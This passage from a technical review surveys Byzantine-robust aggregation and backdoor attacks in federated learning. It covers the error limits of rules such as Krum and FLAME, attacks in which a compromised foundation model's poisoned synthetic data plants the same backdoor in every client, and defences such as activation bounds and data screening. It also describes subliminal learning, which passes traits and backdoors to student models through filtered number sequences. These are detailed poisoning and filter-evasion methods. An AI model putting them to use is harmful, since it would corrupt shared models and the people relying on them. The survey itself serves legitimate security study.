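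The assumption of one vector space fails when the hospitals' networks have different architectures. It can also fail, less obviously, with LoRA, even if all clients use the same adapter architecture. Suppose two clients have one-number matrices. One has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, so its change to the model is 1, and the other has $B = 3$ and $A = 3$, so its change is 9. The average change is 5, but a server that averages $B$ and $A$ separately gets $2 \times 2 = 4$. A client with $B = 2$ and $A = 0.5$ makes the same change as the first client, yet Krum would treat their adapters as different. A server can avoid both problems by multiplying each client's matrices before comparing or combining the results, but it must then handle much larger matrices.

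Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. Sun and colleagues point out that cryptographic range proofs could still enforce a limit on their length, though efficient versions were an open research problem in 2019. Nguyen and colleagues developed a version of FLAME that keeps updates private through secure multi-party computation.

### The error that remains

Even if the server is clean and most clients are honest, differences between the honest clients limit what any rule can achieve. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a general measure of robustness for aggregation rules. Take any group $S$ of $n - f$ clients, which might be the honest ones, and let $\bar g_S$ be the mean of its updates. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for every such group,

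$$\lVert F(g_1, \dots, g_n) - \bar g_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert g_i - \bar g_S \rVert^2$$

The squared error is therefore at most $\kappa$ times the variance among the honest clients. For a slightly modified version of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n - 2f}\right)$$

With 20 clients, $\kappa$ is 6.75 if two are Byzantine and 18 if eight are. When the honest updates are identical, their variance is zero and the rule returns exactly the right answer.

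A better rule can reduce $\kappa$ but can't remove the error. Suppose four hospitals send 1.0 and the fifth sends 3.0. If the fifth is Byzantine, the right answer is 1.0. If it is honest and has unusual patients, the right answer is the mean of all five, 1.4. The server receives the same numbers either way, so any value it outputs will be off by at least 0.2 in one of the two cases.

The same argument works for any number of clients. If $f$ of the $n$ clients differ from the rest by $D$, the two possible answers are $fD/n$ apart. Write $G^2$ for the variance among the clients when all of them are honest. For small $f/n$, the worst-case squared error is then at least

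$$\left(\frac{fD}{2n}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{f}{n} \cdot G^2$$

This is the error floor, and it grows with both the Byzantine fraction and the differences among honest clients.

A similar floor applies to training as a whole. Molodtsov and colleagues express the differences between honest clients with two numbers, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$:

$$\lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

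Here $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $f$ is the overall loss. They credit Karimireddy, He and Jaggi with the result that training can reach any desired accuracy despite Byzantine clients only if $\delta_1 = 0$. In that case the honest clients' gradients all vanish at the same point, so one model suits all of them. Otherwise a term with $\delta_1$ stays in the error bound however long training lasts. Xu and colleagues similarly find that, with non-IID data, Byzantine clients affect SignGuard's final error even if its filter removes every malicious gradient.

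Collecting more data helps only when clients' data is alike. For IID data with $N$ examples per client and a Byzantine fraction $\alpha$, Yin and colleagues show that, at least for some well-behaved losses, no algorithm can have an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}}$$

Quadrupling the number of examples each client has halves the sampling noise in its gradient. When hospitals specialise in different diseases, more data makes the estimate of each hospital's gradient more precise, but the gradients still differ.

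The size of the model can matter too. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d is the number of trained weights, when the only assumption about the gradients is a limit on their variance in any direction. This factor, which better estimators avoid, is about 3,300 for a network with 11 million weights but only 256 for a LoRA adapter with 65,536. The median and trimmed mean may therefore suit adapters better than full models, although a worst-case bound doesn't show how large the errors are in practice.

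### Why a model can converge with a backdoor

These guarantees concern the honest clients' average loss on ordinary data. A backdoor can leave that loss unchanged, just as it leaves clean accuracy unchanged, so a proof of convergence does not rule one out. The attacker can also exploit the remaining error, because the guarantee limits the result's distance from the honest mean but not the direction, and large networks can change in many directions that hardly affect ordinary accuracy.

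*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports an attack on Krum with ten clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client trained its update to achieve its own target while maintaining good ordinary performance. Krum selected this client's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attack succeeded, and the model still converged to good performance. Krum discards all updates except one, so each time it selects the attacker's, the attacker determines the whole change for that round.

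### Recent tests

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that the median and trimmed mean are good enough if the server first makes the updates more alike. Their method is called FoundationFL, but it doesn't involve a foundation model; the name refers to "foundational" aggregation rules. In each round the server does the following:

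1. It records the largest and smallest value for every weight, which gives two extreme vectors, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$.
2. It gives each client the score $s_i = \min(\lVert g_i - g_{\max} \rVert,\ \lVert g_i - g_{\min} \rVert)$, the distance to the nearer extreme.
3. It takes the update with the highest score and makes $n/2$ copies of it.
4. It applies the median or trimmed mean to the clients' updates and the copies together.

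In most of their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. Under an attack designed for the median and trimmed mean, the median's error rate rose from 5% to 23%, but it stayed at 5% with the added copies. Krum's error rate rose from 10% to 90% under an attack designed for Krum. FLAME's rose less, from 7% to 17% in its worst case.

The results for backdoors depended heavily on the dataset. Fang and colleagues tried a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each malicious client trains on part of the trigger. With the trimmed mean, the attack succeeded 2% of the time on MNIST but 96% of the time on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model still classified 72% of ordinary images correctly. With the added copies, the attack succeeded only 1% of the time on CIFAR-10.

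This is strong evidence that the third assumption matters and that a server can sometimes compensate when that assumption fails. But fifty identical copies lower the variance automatically, without bringing the honest clients' updates closer together. The copies give one client's update extra weight, so a hospital with unusual patients may lose influence. The convergence proof also covers a different method, in which the server makes the synthetic updates from clean data that resembles the clients' data. Both the proof and the experiments assume a secure server.

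Fang and colleagues varied which labels each client held, down to four of the ten digits. Hospitals may instead have the same diagnoses but very different images. *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this domain skew and tests existing defences under it. One dataset contains digits from four sources, and the other, PACS, contains objects shown as paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Each federation had 20 clients, and 40% of those in each domain were attackers. The table gives average attack success rates on the honest clients, for DBA and for an attack in which all attackers use the same full trigger.

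| Defence | Digits, full trigger | PACS, full trigger | Digits, DBA | PACS, DBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Multi-Krum (averages several selected updates) | 98.6% | 100% | 87.8% | 93.1% |
| FLAME | 95.9% | 100% | 94.3% | 7.0% |
| FLTrust | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LockDown (uses pruning) | 32.1% | 54.0% | 34.3% | 16.4% |
| MASA (a newer filter) | 34.9% | 12.0% | 41.8% | 11.0% |
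| DoBlock | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that existing defences fail under domain skew, which is broadly right, although FLAME stopped most of the distributed attack on PACS and MASA reduced every attack considerably. FLTrust's results are hard to interpret because its model classified only 12% of ordinary digits correctly in the full-trigger test. With ten digits, that is little better than guessing, so the model had failed altogether and the 100% attack success rate does not indicate a hidden backdoor.

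A filter that keeps the largest group of similar updates may separate clients by domain instead of separating honest clients from attackers. In the full-trigger test on PACS, FLAME's model classified 99.7% of photographs correctly but only 41.7% of sketches, compared with 90.6% and 88.9% for plain averaging. FLAME probably treated honest clients with sketches as outliers and removed them.

The share of attackers was also high, at eight out of 20, the most that Krum's condition allows. In one of Fang and colleagues' MNIST tests, FLAME held a backdoor to a 2% success rate, but that test used half the share of attackers, a different attack and images from a single source. Comparing the two studies can't show how much each difference contributed. Tan and colleagues didn't include FoundationFL in their comparison, so its performance under domain skew remains unknown.

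DoBlock, Tan and colleagues' own defence, doesn't need to identify attackers. Classifiers can learn to connect a trigger with a label, so each client keeps its classifier private and shares only a small module that adapts the style of images, such as brightness and texture. Tan and colleagues designed this module so that it can't learn that connection. The server averages the modules. This is another case where attackers have less influence because clients share less.

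DoBlock's protection depends on each client training its classifier on clean local data. If the server supplies poisoned synthetic scans, a hospital's classifier can learn the backdoor locally, and DoBlock would not stop it because it did not come from another client. This follows from the design, but Tan and colleagues did not test a server that supplies training data.

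## Backdoors that pass from the server's foundation model to the clients

Robust aggregation acts only on what clients send, so it can't stop a backdoor that comes from the server. In experiments since 2023, researchers have planted such backdoors by having a foundation model generate poisoned training data. Every client in the federation ended up with the same backdoor, and most of the defences the researchers tried made little difference.

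In older attacks, the attacker releases a backdoored model and waits for someone to use it. BadPre and NeuBA, both from 2021, plant a backdoor in a language model during pre-training, before anyone has chosen a task for it. In NeuBA, the attacker trains the model to give every input with the trigger the same internal representation, so a classifier later built on the model tends to give all those inputs the same label. BadPrompt (2022) attacks models adapted with a continuous prompt, a list of trained numbers that goes in front of the user's text. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* cites work by Chou and colleagues, who planted backdoors in image-generating diffusion models while training or fine-tuning them.

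These attacks reach people who download the model or the prompt. The hospitals in a federation may receive neither, because the company wants to keep its model private. They may still receive data the model generated, or a small network trained on that data.

### From one query to every client

Li, Wu and Wang tested the most complete version of this attack in 2024. The attacker tampers once with the server's queries to its foundation model and then takes no further part. Training runs as follows:

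1. The foundation model generates labelled synthetic data. Some of the examples contain the trigger and have the attacker's target as their label.
2. The server trains a starting model on this data and sends it to all clients.
3. Each client fine-tunes the model on its own clean data, which weakens the backdoor, and returns the weights.
4. The server averages the weights. It then improves the average by distillation, using the clients' models as teachers and the same synthetic data as the transfer dataset. It sends out the result, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

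If the clients have different architectures, the server keeps one starting model for each architecture and averages only client models with the same architecture. Distillation then transfers knowledge between the groups.

Step 4 renews the backdoor. The server's model $G$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\alpha\,L_{CE}\big(G(x),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\tau^2 D_{KL}\big(\sigma(G(x)/\tau),\,\sigma(\bar g(x)/\tau)\big)\Big]$$

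where $D$ is the synthetic dataset and $\bar g(x)$ is the average of the clients' logits for example $x$. The cross-entropy $L_{CE}$ penalises $G$ for disagreeing with the label $y$. The divergence $D_{KL}$ penalises it for disagreeing with the clients, after the function $\sigma$ has turned logits into probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more or less even, and $\alpha$ sets how much the labels count. Li, Wu and Wang used $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$.

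On a triggered example the label is the attacker's target, so the cross-entropy term teaches the backdoor directly. The divergence term teaches it too if the clients already have it. A short calculation shows how the two combine. Let $q$ be the probability that the clients together give to the target. If the server trains until the loss is as low as possible, and the divergence has its usual order (from teachers to student), its own model gives the target the probability

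$$p = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,q = 0.2 + 0.8\,q$$

Suppose the hospitals start with clean models, which give "healthy" a probability of 0.05 on a tumour scan with the bright square. After one round, the server's model gives it 0.24. If the hospitals' models kept this entire increase, the next two rounds would raise the probability to 0.39 and then 0.51, and the model would classify the scan as healthy. In practice the backdoor grows more slowly, because the hospitals train on clean scans between rounds and the server trains for only a few iterations per round. If the hospitals' models start with a backdoor instead, the server only has to restore what local training has removed.

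Without labels, $\alpha = 0$ and the formula gives $p = q$, so clean clients produce a clean server model even if the synthetic data contains triggers. FedMD's distillation step uses no labels, since clients only match their average prediction. A backdoor therefore has to get into FedMD earlier, when each client trains on the labelled public data.

*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, in which a student learns a backdoor from a clean teacher in ordinary distillation without a federation. A clean teacher normally ignores the trigger and gives the right answer, which works against the backdoor, but it makes mistakes on images altered to fool it. Ma and colleagues put the trigger on such images, so that the teacher's wrong answers taught the student to connect the trigger with the target. They report that the attack still worked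 when they poisoned only 10% of the training images in a single class. A federation therefore can't rely on clean teachers alone, although this attacker has to know which images fool the teacher, and the attacker who tampers with a query may not know that.

### Results for images and text

Li, Wu and Wang used DALL-E to generate images and GPT-4 to generate text, with 10,000 examples for each task. The images imitated CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and the text imitated AG-News, a collection of news items on four topics. The trigger appeared in 20% of the synthetic examples in every class except the target. The clients used much smaller models, with ResNet-18 for images and DistilBERT, a compact language model, for text. All clients trained on clean real data for 50 rounds.

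The table gives attack success rates on images when all clients had the same architecture. Each round included 10 clients in federations of 100, 8 in federations of 20, and all clients in smaller federations.

| Data and number of clients | No attack | Malicious client | Poisoned synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID, 100 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, 100 | 7.6% | 8.1% | 93.5% |
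| CIFAR-10, IID, 10 | 2.0% | 40.6% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, 10 | 11.3% | 29.4% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, IID, 20 | 0.5% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID, 20 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100, IID, 5 | 0.3% | 63.9% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID, 5 | 0.4% | 19.6% | 83.4% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed; the largest fall, in the first row, was from 66.3% to 63.9%. With mixed architectures, the success rates were similar, between 85% and 96%. On AG-News, in federations of ten clients, the attack succeeded on 71% to 79% of triggered texts.

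The number of clients has little effect on an attack through poisoned data, because every client receives the starting model. It greatly affects an attack by a malicious client, which can act only in the rounds it joins. If one client in 100 is malicious and 10 take part in each round, the malicious client joins about five rounds out of 50.

The malicious client's 4% is still a poor measure of what such a client can do. Li, Wu and Wang amplified its updates by only 300%, but an attacker needs a factor of ten to replace an average over ten clients of equal size, for the same reason that the smallest of the three hospitals had to send $10\,U$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker scaled its update to replace the joint model and reached 100% in a single round of ordinary federated averaging. The table is therefore good evidence that poisoned synthetic data works, but much weaker evidence that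 attacks by clients fail.

### The two papers from 2023

Li, Wu and Wang tested parts of this attack in two earlier papers, one with additional co-authors. The three experiments differ in what clients send and where the poisoned data enters.

| | *Backdoor Threats* (2023) | Li, Wu and Wang (2023) | Li, Wu and Wang (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client architectures | Identical | Mixed, with a test of identical ones | Identical and mixed |
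| Clients send | Weights | Predictions on the synthetic data | Weights |
| Poisoned data used for | Starting model | Starting models and distillation | Starting models and distillation |
| Defences tested | None | None | Seven |

*Backdoor Threats* follows GPT-FL but trains the starting model on poisoned data. With 100 clients, the backdoor succeeded on over 99% of triggered inputs from SST-2, a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative, and on 94% to 96% of triggered inputs from AG-News.

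On SST-2, in a federation of ten clients with IID data, the model classified 42% of triggered positive reviews as negative even without an attack. The attack raised this to 99.8%, so the backdoor accounts for only part of that rate. The AG-News results are easier to interpret because the rate without an attack was at most about 2%.

In the ten-client federations, a single malicious client was as effective as the poisoned data. Its attack success rate reached 100% on SST-2 and almost 99% on AG-News, without scaling up its updates. In this paper, attacking through the server has an advantage only in large federations.

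Li, Wu and Wang's other 2023 paper uses FedMD and had more uneven results. With 50 clients and non-IID data, the attack succeeded on 86% of triggered film reviews, 72% of news items and 84% of CIFAR-10 images. With five clients, it succeeded on 87% of images but only 20% of news items, compared with 42% for an attack by a malicious client. When all five clients had the same architecture, the attack succeeded on 76% of news items. The paper describes the results for the two cases as consistent, which doesn't fit these numbers. Its tables don't report variation between runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

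The attack was also easier to notice in FedMD. On non-IID CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 48.2% to 43.0% with 50 clients and from 44.1% to 39.3% with five.

The "mixed architectures" in both papers are similar. Every image client used ResNet-18 as its core, and every text client used DistilBERT. The clients differed only in the one to three extra pairs of layers before the output. Clients with unrelated architectures would be a harder test, although the attack doesn't obviously depend on similarity, since each client in FedMD learns the backdoor independently from the data.

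This paper's comparison with malicious clients has another flaw. Li, Wu and Wang added triggered examples with *correct* labels to the public dataset to help the malicious client spread its backdoor. Every client trained on those labels at the start, which would teach its model to ignore the trigger. The film review results suggest that this hindered the attack. With 50 clients, IID data and identical architectures, 38.2% of triggered reviews got the target label when nobody attacked, but only 0.2% did when the malicious client took part.

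### Starting model or distillation?

The 2024 attack uses the poisoned data twice, so Li, Wu and Wang also tested each use alone, with ten clients and IID CIFAR-10. The full attack stayed above 80% throughout training.

With a clean starting model and poisoned distillation data, the backdoor took 40 rounds to reach an 80% success rate. This fits the calculation above, in which the labels push the model a little further towards the target each round. With a poisoned starting model and clean distillation data, the backdoor worked at first, but its success rate fell to about 10% by the end because the clients' training on their own clean data weakened it and nothing reinforced it. Mixed architectures gave similar results.

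A company that discovers poisoned data in its transfer dataset therefore has a reason to replace it even late in training. But the 10% that remained is well above the 2% in a federation without an attack, so replacement alone wouldn't make the models safe.

*Backdoor Threats* seems to contradict the fading. It poisons only the starting model, yet the text backdoors were almost intact after 50 rounds, and on CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded 74% of the time with IID data and 79% with non-IID data. The set-ups differ in several ways that could explain this:

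- In the later experiment the server also trained on clean synthetic images every round. In *Backdoor Threats* there was no distillation, so the model saw less clean data.
- Clients trained for three iterations per round in *Backdoor Threats* and five in the later experiment.
- The CIFAR-10 trigger in *Backdoor Threats* was a tennis ball next to a dog, with "cat" as the target. The later experiment put a standard artificial pattern on images of every class except the target.
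- *Backdoor Threats* tested CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which 15 took part in each round. All ten took part in the later experiment.

No experiment separates these causes. The clean distillation is plausibly the main one, because it adds training on correctly labelled data at the point where the full attack adds poisoned data. If so, a federation that uses synthetic data only for its starting model, as GPT-FL does, can't rely on the clients' training to remove a backdoor.

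Other settings mattered less in the 2024 paper. Changing the temperature had almost no effect, and giving clients more training relative to the server's distillation lowered the success rate only slightly. Surprisingly, raising $\alpha$ above 0.6, which gives the poisoned labels more weight, reduced the success rate from 85% to 65%. This suggests that once all clients have the backdoor, their agreement with each other sustains it better than the labels do.

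### Seven defences

Li, Wu and Wang then tested seven defences. Five are classical defences or close relatives: a limit on the length of updates, the same limit with added noise (labelled DP, for differential privacy), Krum, SignGuard and pruning. The other two are ClipCluster, which combines clipping with clustering, and RFOUT, which removes outliers. The table shows attack success rates for two non-IID federations with identical architectures. It also shows the largest loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, across the 16 image settings.

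| Defence | CIFAR-10, 100 clients | CIFAR-100, 5 clients | Largest accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 83.4% | |
| Length limit | 89.5% | 45.5% | 12.9 |
| Length limit with noise | 90.2% | 43.7% | 18.5 |
| Krum | 92.7% | 79.2% | 44.4 |
| ClipCluster | 95.9% | 80.0% | 14.7 |
| SignGuard | 92.9% | 81.1% | 0.8 |
| RFOUT | 92.7% | 81.5% | 4.2 |
| Pruning | 71.6% | 64.9% | 2.9 |

Six of the seven defenses work on the clients' updates and assume that the server is clean. SignGuard, ClipCluster and RFOUT look for clients that differ from the rest. In this attack, every client is honest and started from the same backdoored weights, so there is no malicious client to remove. SignGuard and RFOUT therefore neither helped nor hurt much.

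Any client Krum picks is honest, but that client's model also has the backdoor. Krum also assumes that honest updates lie close together, which fails with non-IID data. The client it picks may have seen only a few of the classes. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, Krum lowered clean accuracy by 44 points, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

Norm clipping is meant to stop attackers who send unusually large updates, and none of these clients do. Noise can damage a backdoor from any source, but it damages ordinary skills too. The server also clips, averages and adds noise before it distils on the poisoned data, so distillation can restore whatever the defences removed.

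Even so, the limit cut the success rate from 83% to 46% on CIFAR-100 with five clients. Li, Wu and Wang don't explain why. Honest updates weaken the backdoor, so clipping them should, if anything, protect it. The result is a reason not to dismiss these defences completely, especially since the limit lowered accuracy by less than four points there.

Pruning does not depend on a clean server in the same way. It comes after the last round, so no distillation follows it, and it relies on the clients' own clean data. It still left success rates between 62% and 87% on images. Part of the backdoor may share neurons with ordinary images, and pruning leaves those in place. The test may also have been too gentle. Li, Wu and Wang always removed 20% of the neurons, and since this never cost more than 2.9 points of accuracy on images, a defender could probably have removed more. (Other defences for the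 receiving client, such as limits on how strongly neurons can respond, were not among the seven.)

The paper's own tables contradict two of its statements. The first is that the settings of each defence kept the loss of accuracy within 10%. The loss exceeded 10 points in 16 of the 112 image tests, mostly with Krum or added noise, and in 3 of the 16 text tests, all with added noise. These defences therefore look even less useful than the paper's summary suggests, because they failed to stop the attack and sometimes reduced accuracy by more than the paper states.

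The paper also calls pruning the most effective defence. On CIFAR-10, pruning gave the lowest attack success rate in seven of eight settings, though one of these figures may be a copying error, because the pruning results for 10 and for 100 clients with IID data are identical to the last digit. On CIFAR-100, the length limit, with or without noise, did better than pruning in all eight settings. On AG-News, pruning was best in one of four settings, where it reduced the success rate from 76% to 38%. Adding noise was best in the other three, with success rates between 39% and 51%, but it lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points. Pruning is the best choice when accuracy must be preserved, which may be what the paper means by "most effective".

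### How far the results reach

The clients' models in all these experiments were small classifiers, and some had low accuracy (30% on IID CIFAR-100 with 20 clients). Nobody in these studies attacked a model that labels every point in a scan, such as a hospital's network for outlining tumours.

The poisoning rate was also high. Poisoning 20% of the images in nine of the ten classes puts about 1,800 bad images in the 10,000 for CIFAR-10. Anyone who looked at 50 random images would almost certainly see several with the trigger and a wrong label. In the FedMD experiments, a poisoning rate of 5% was enough for an attack success rate of about 75%. At that poisoning rate, a random sample of 50 has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing no bad images, so the attack depends somewhat less on carelessness than the main experiments suggest. The 2024 paper found attack success rates above 80% once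 the poisoning rate exceeded 10%. None of the papers reports how often GPT-4 and DALL-E followed the malicious instructions, which would determine the poisoning rate an attacker could reach in practice.

Independent replications are hard to find. Xi Li, Chen Wu and Jiaqi Wang co-wrote all three papers, and Wu also worked on the distillation attack with a clean teacher. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes the attacks from the 2023 FedMD paper and the 2024 paper but does not replicate either. According to the survey, current backdoor attacks on federated learning generally make strong assumptions and are tested in a limited range of experiments. This criticism applies to the three papers, though their results are consistent in direction across four datasets, two kinds of data and several setups.

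*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an outside test, though it uses much larger models and a different attacker. Several clients fine-tune a shared language model of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical, legal or mental-health questions. A malicious server aggregates their updates and trains a backdoor into the final model just before release. When a question contains a certain phrase, the model's answer includes an advertisement, for example for a particular clinic.

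Zhu and colleagues compared sources of poisoned data for this last step in an experiment with four clients and medical questions. They used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to score the answers to ordinary questions out of ten.

| Poisoned data from | Attack success rate | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 7.69 |
| A language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
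| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

Data written by a language model planted the backdoor, but it also spoiled the model's ordinary answers, which users would probably notice. Using the clients' own data avoided this problem, but the server doesn't have that data in an honest federation. So Zhu and colleagues had the server recover some of the words in the clients' data from their updates and use another language model to write examples based on them. This gave a 95% success rate and a score of 7.41. The attack also worked when secure aggregation hid the individual updates, because the sum of the updates still revealed enough about the clients' data.

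This supports the general claim that a server can plant a backdoor without help from any client, and extends that claim to models that write text. It doesn't confirm the specific attack through a compromised foundation model. Zhu and colleagues' server plants its backdoor deliberately and as the last step, because they expect honest updates to weaken any backdoor planted earlier. In Li, Wu and Wang's experiments, the clients train on real data after the synthetic data has been used. That order may explain why clean accuracy held up, since local training can correct for unrealistic synthetic examples. It also gives the clients a chance to weaken the backdoor, and it is still unknown how the two effects balance in models of this size.

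## Defences for clients that receive a compromised model or dataset

When every client carries the same backdoor, comparing clients with each other does not reveal it, so a defender needs another standard for what is normal. Researchers have tried basing that standard on the usual range of a model's internal activations, the appearance of clean training data or the behaviour of clean foundation models. Clients also have real data that they trust, which the server lacks.

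### Limiting activations

Backdoored models often contain neurons that respond far more strongly to triggered inputs than to ordinary ones. *Securing Federated Learning Against Novel and Classic Backdoor Threats* (Bi and Li, 2024) proposes a defence that caps these responses. It is meant for the attack in which someone tampers with the server's queries so that the foundation model returns poisoned synthetic data. The attacker could be a company that writes prompts or manages API access for the server.

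The server calculates the caps in every round, after it has averaged the clients' weights and distilled on the synthetic data $D$. Each chosen layer $l$ gets a vector of upper bounds $z_l$, and the model replaces any activation above its bound with the bound itself. Write $g_c(x)$ for the original logit for class $c$ and $\bar g_c(x; Z)$ for the logit with all the bounds $Z$ in place. The server looks for the bounds that minimise

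$$H(Z,\lambda) = \sum_{x \in D}\sum_{c}\big[\bar g_c(x;Z) - g_c(x)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert z_l \rVert_2$$

The first term penalises any change in the model's outputs and the second penalises large bounds. The server raises $\lambda$ to tighten the bounds if accuracy on the synthetic data has dropped by less than a tolerance $\Delta\pi$, and lowers it if accuracy has dropped by more.

The second term has the largest derivative for the largest bounds in each layer. Its derivative with respect to a bound $z_{l,j}$ is $\lambda z_{l,j}/\lVert z_l \rVert_2$, which is ten times as large for a bound of 10 as for a bound of 1 in the same layer. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 2 on ordinary scans and 10 on scans with the bright square. Lowering its bound from 10 to 2 leaves its output on ordinary scans unchanged and removes most of its response to the trigger.

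Bi and Li tested this on ResNet-18, with bounds on four layers and the same share of poisoned images as Li, Wu and Wang's 2024 experiments. The table shows attack success rates for clients with identical architectures. "Best older defence" is whichever of the seven defences from the previous section did best in that row.

| Data and number of clients | No defence | Best older defence | Activation bounds | Accuracy lost with bounds (points) |
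|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID, 10 | 92.7% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, 10 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 19.2% | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, IID, 10 | 89.0% | 67.2% | 8.3% | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID, 10 | 81.6% | 43.7% | 2.5% | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, IID, 100 | 96.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, 100 | 92.9% | 71.6% | 19.7% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, IID, 100 | 91.0% | 82.2% | 14.0% | 2.7 |
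| CIFAR-100, non-IID, 100 | 89.2% | 53.9% | 8.9% | 2.5 |

With mixed architectures, the bounds left attack success rates between 3% and 23%. This is by far the best result against poisoned synthetic data, though it comes from a single paper. Many of the figures for the older defences match those in Li, Wu and Wang's 2024 paper, so they don't count as a second test of those defences.

The bounds were less effective against ordinary malicious clients. With two attackers among ten clients on CIFAR-10, three kinds of trigger succeeded 60% to 97% of the time without a defence and 22% to 41% with the bounds. Accuracy fell by up to 6.8 points. Bi and Li ran no older defences in this test, so the results don't show whether the bounds stop malicious clients better than Krum or FLAME, which were designed for that purpose.

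The server's bounds may be unreliable if it tunes them on poisoned data. On a triggered image, the original logits favour the attacker's target, so the first term of $H$ rewards bounds that preserve the backdoor. The accuracy check has the same flaw if it uses the synthetic labels. For CIFAR-10, roughly 1,800 of the 10,000 images are poisoned, and a perfectly repaired model would not match their false labels, so its measured accuracy could fall by 18 points. This exceeds the 10 points that Bi and Li set for $\Delta\pi$, so the server would loosen the bounds.

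Their results are better than this arithmetic suggests, possibly because the server runs only five tuning steps per round and $\lambda$ never converges. Poisoned tuning data also can't be the only problem. With the same type of trigger, ten clients and IID data, the bounds left an attack success rate of 5% when the synthetic data was poisoned and 29% when the attackers were clients. Bi and Li didn't test the harder case of an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep its activations within the normal range.

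A malicious server defeats the method easily, since the server applies the bounds and can leave them out. Even an honest server has to pass them on at the end. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so a client that receives the weights without the bounds still has a backdoored model. (During training Bi and Li's server withholds the bounds on purpose, to stop malicious clients from adapting to them.)

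A hospital could calculate the bounds on its own private scans instead of $D$. The first term would then preserve only the model's behaviour on clean data, so the objection about poisoning would no longer apply. This is an inference from the method, not a result from an experiment in a federation. The hospital would also have to check how the model performs on rare diseases, because bounds tuned on common cases could cut off activations that matter only for rare ones.

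### Screening the synthetic data

Screening works if poisoned examples look different from clean ones, as they did in Li, Wu and Wang's image experiments. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two automatic filters on a text dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. One flagged examples with unusually frequent words, and the other used a language model to judge each example. Both caught every triggered example, and they wrongly flagged 0% and 6% of the others, respectively.

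Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows how screening can fail. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A teacher model receives the instruction to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers.
2. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. A student model trains on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
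4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

A reviewer would find nothing to remove from this data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. A simplified version takes a few lines. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where the small change $\Delta$ holds the trait. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and a training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by about $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

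$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never points away from $\Delta$, whatever $x$ is about. If the student has a different architecture, its weight vector has a different length and the argument doesn't apply.

Backdoors can also spread this way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. It then trained students, built on the same 9-billion-parameter model, on about 90,000 number sequences generated by the teacher. The sequences contained no names and no French, but the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. The rate ranged from 15% to 39% across students and was 95.5% for the teachers.

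The form of the data made a large difference. Those students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next number. A student that saw only the numbers needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17% and ended at 8.5%. A hidden backdoor is therefore harder to pass to clients when a federation distributes only synthetic text than when it also distributes the foundation model's probabilities.

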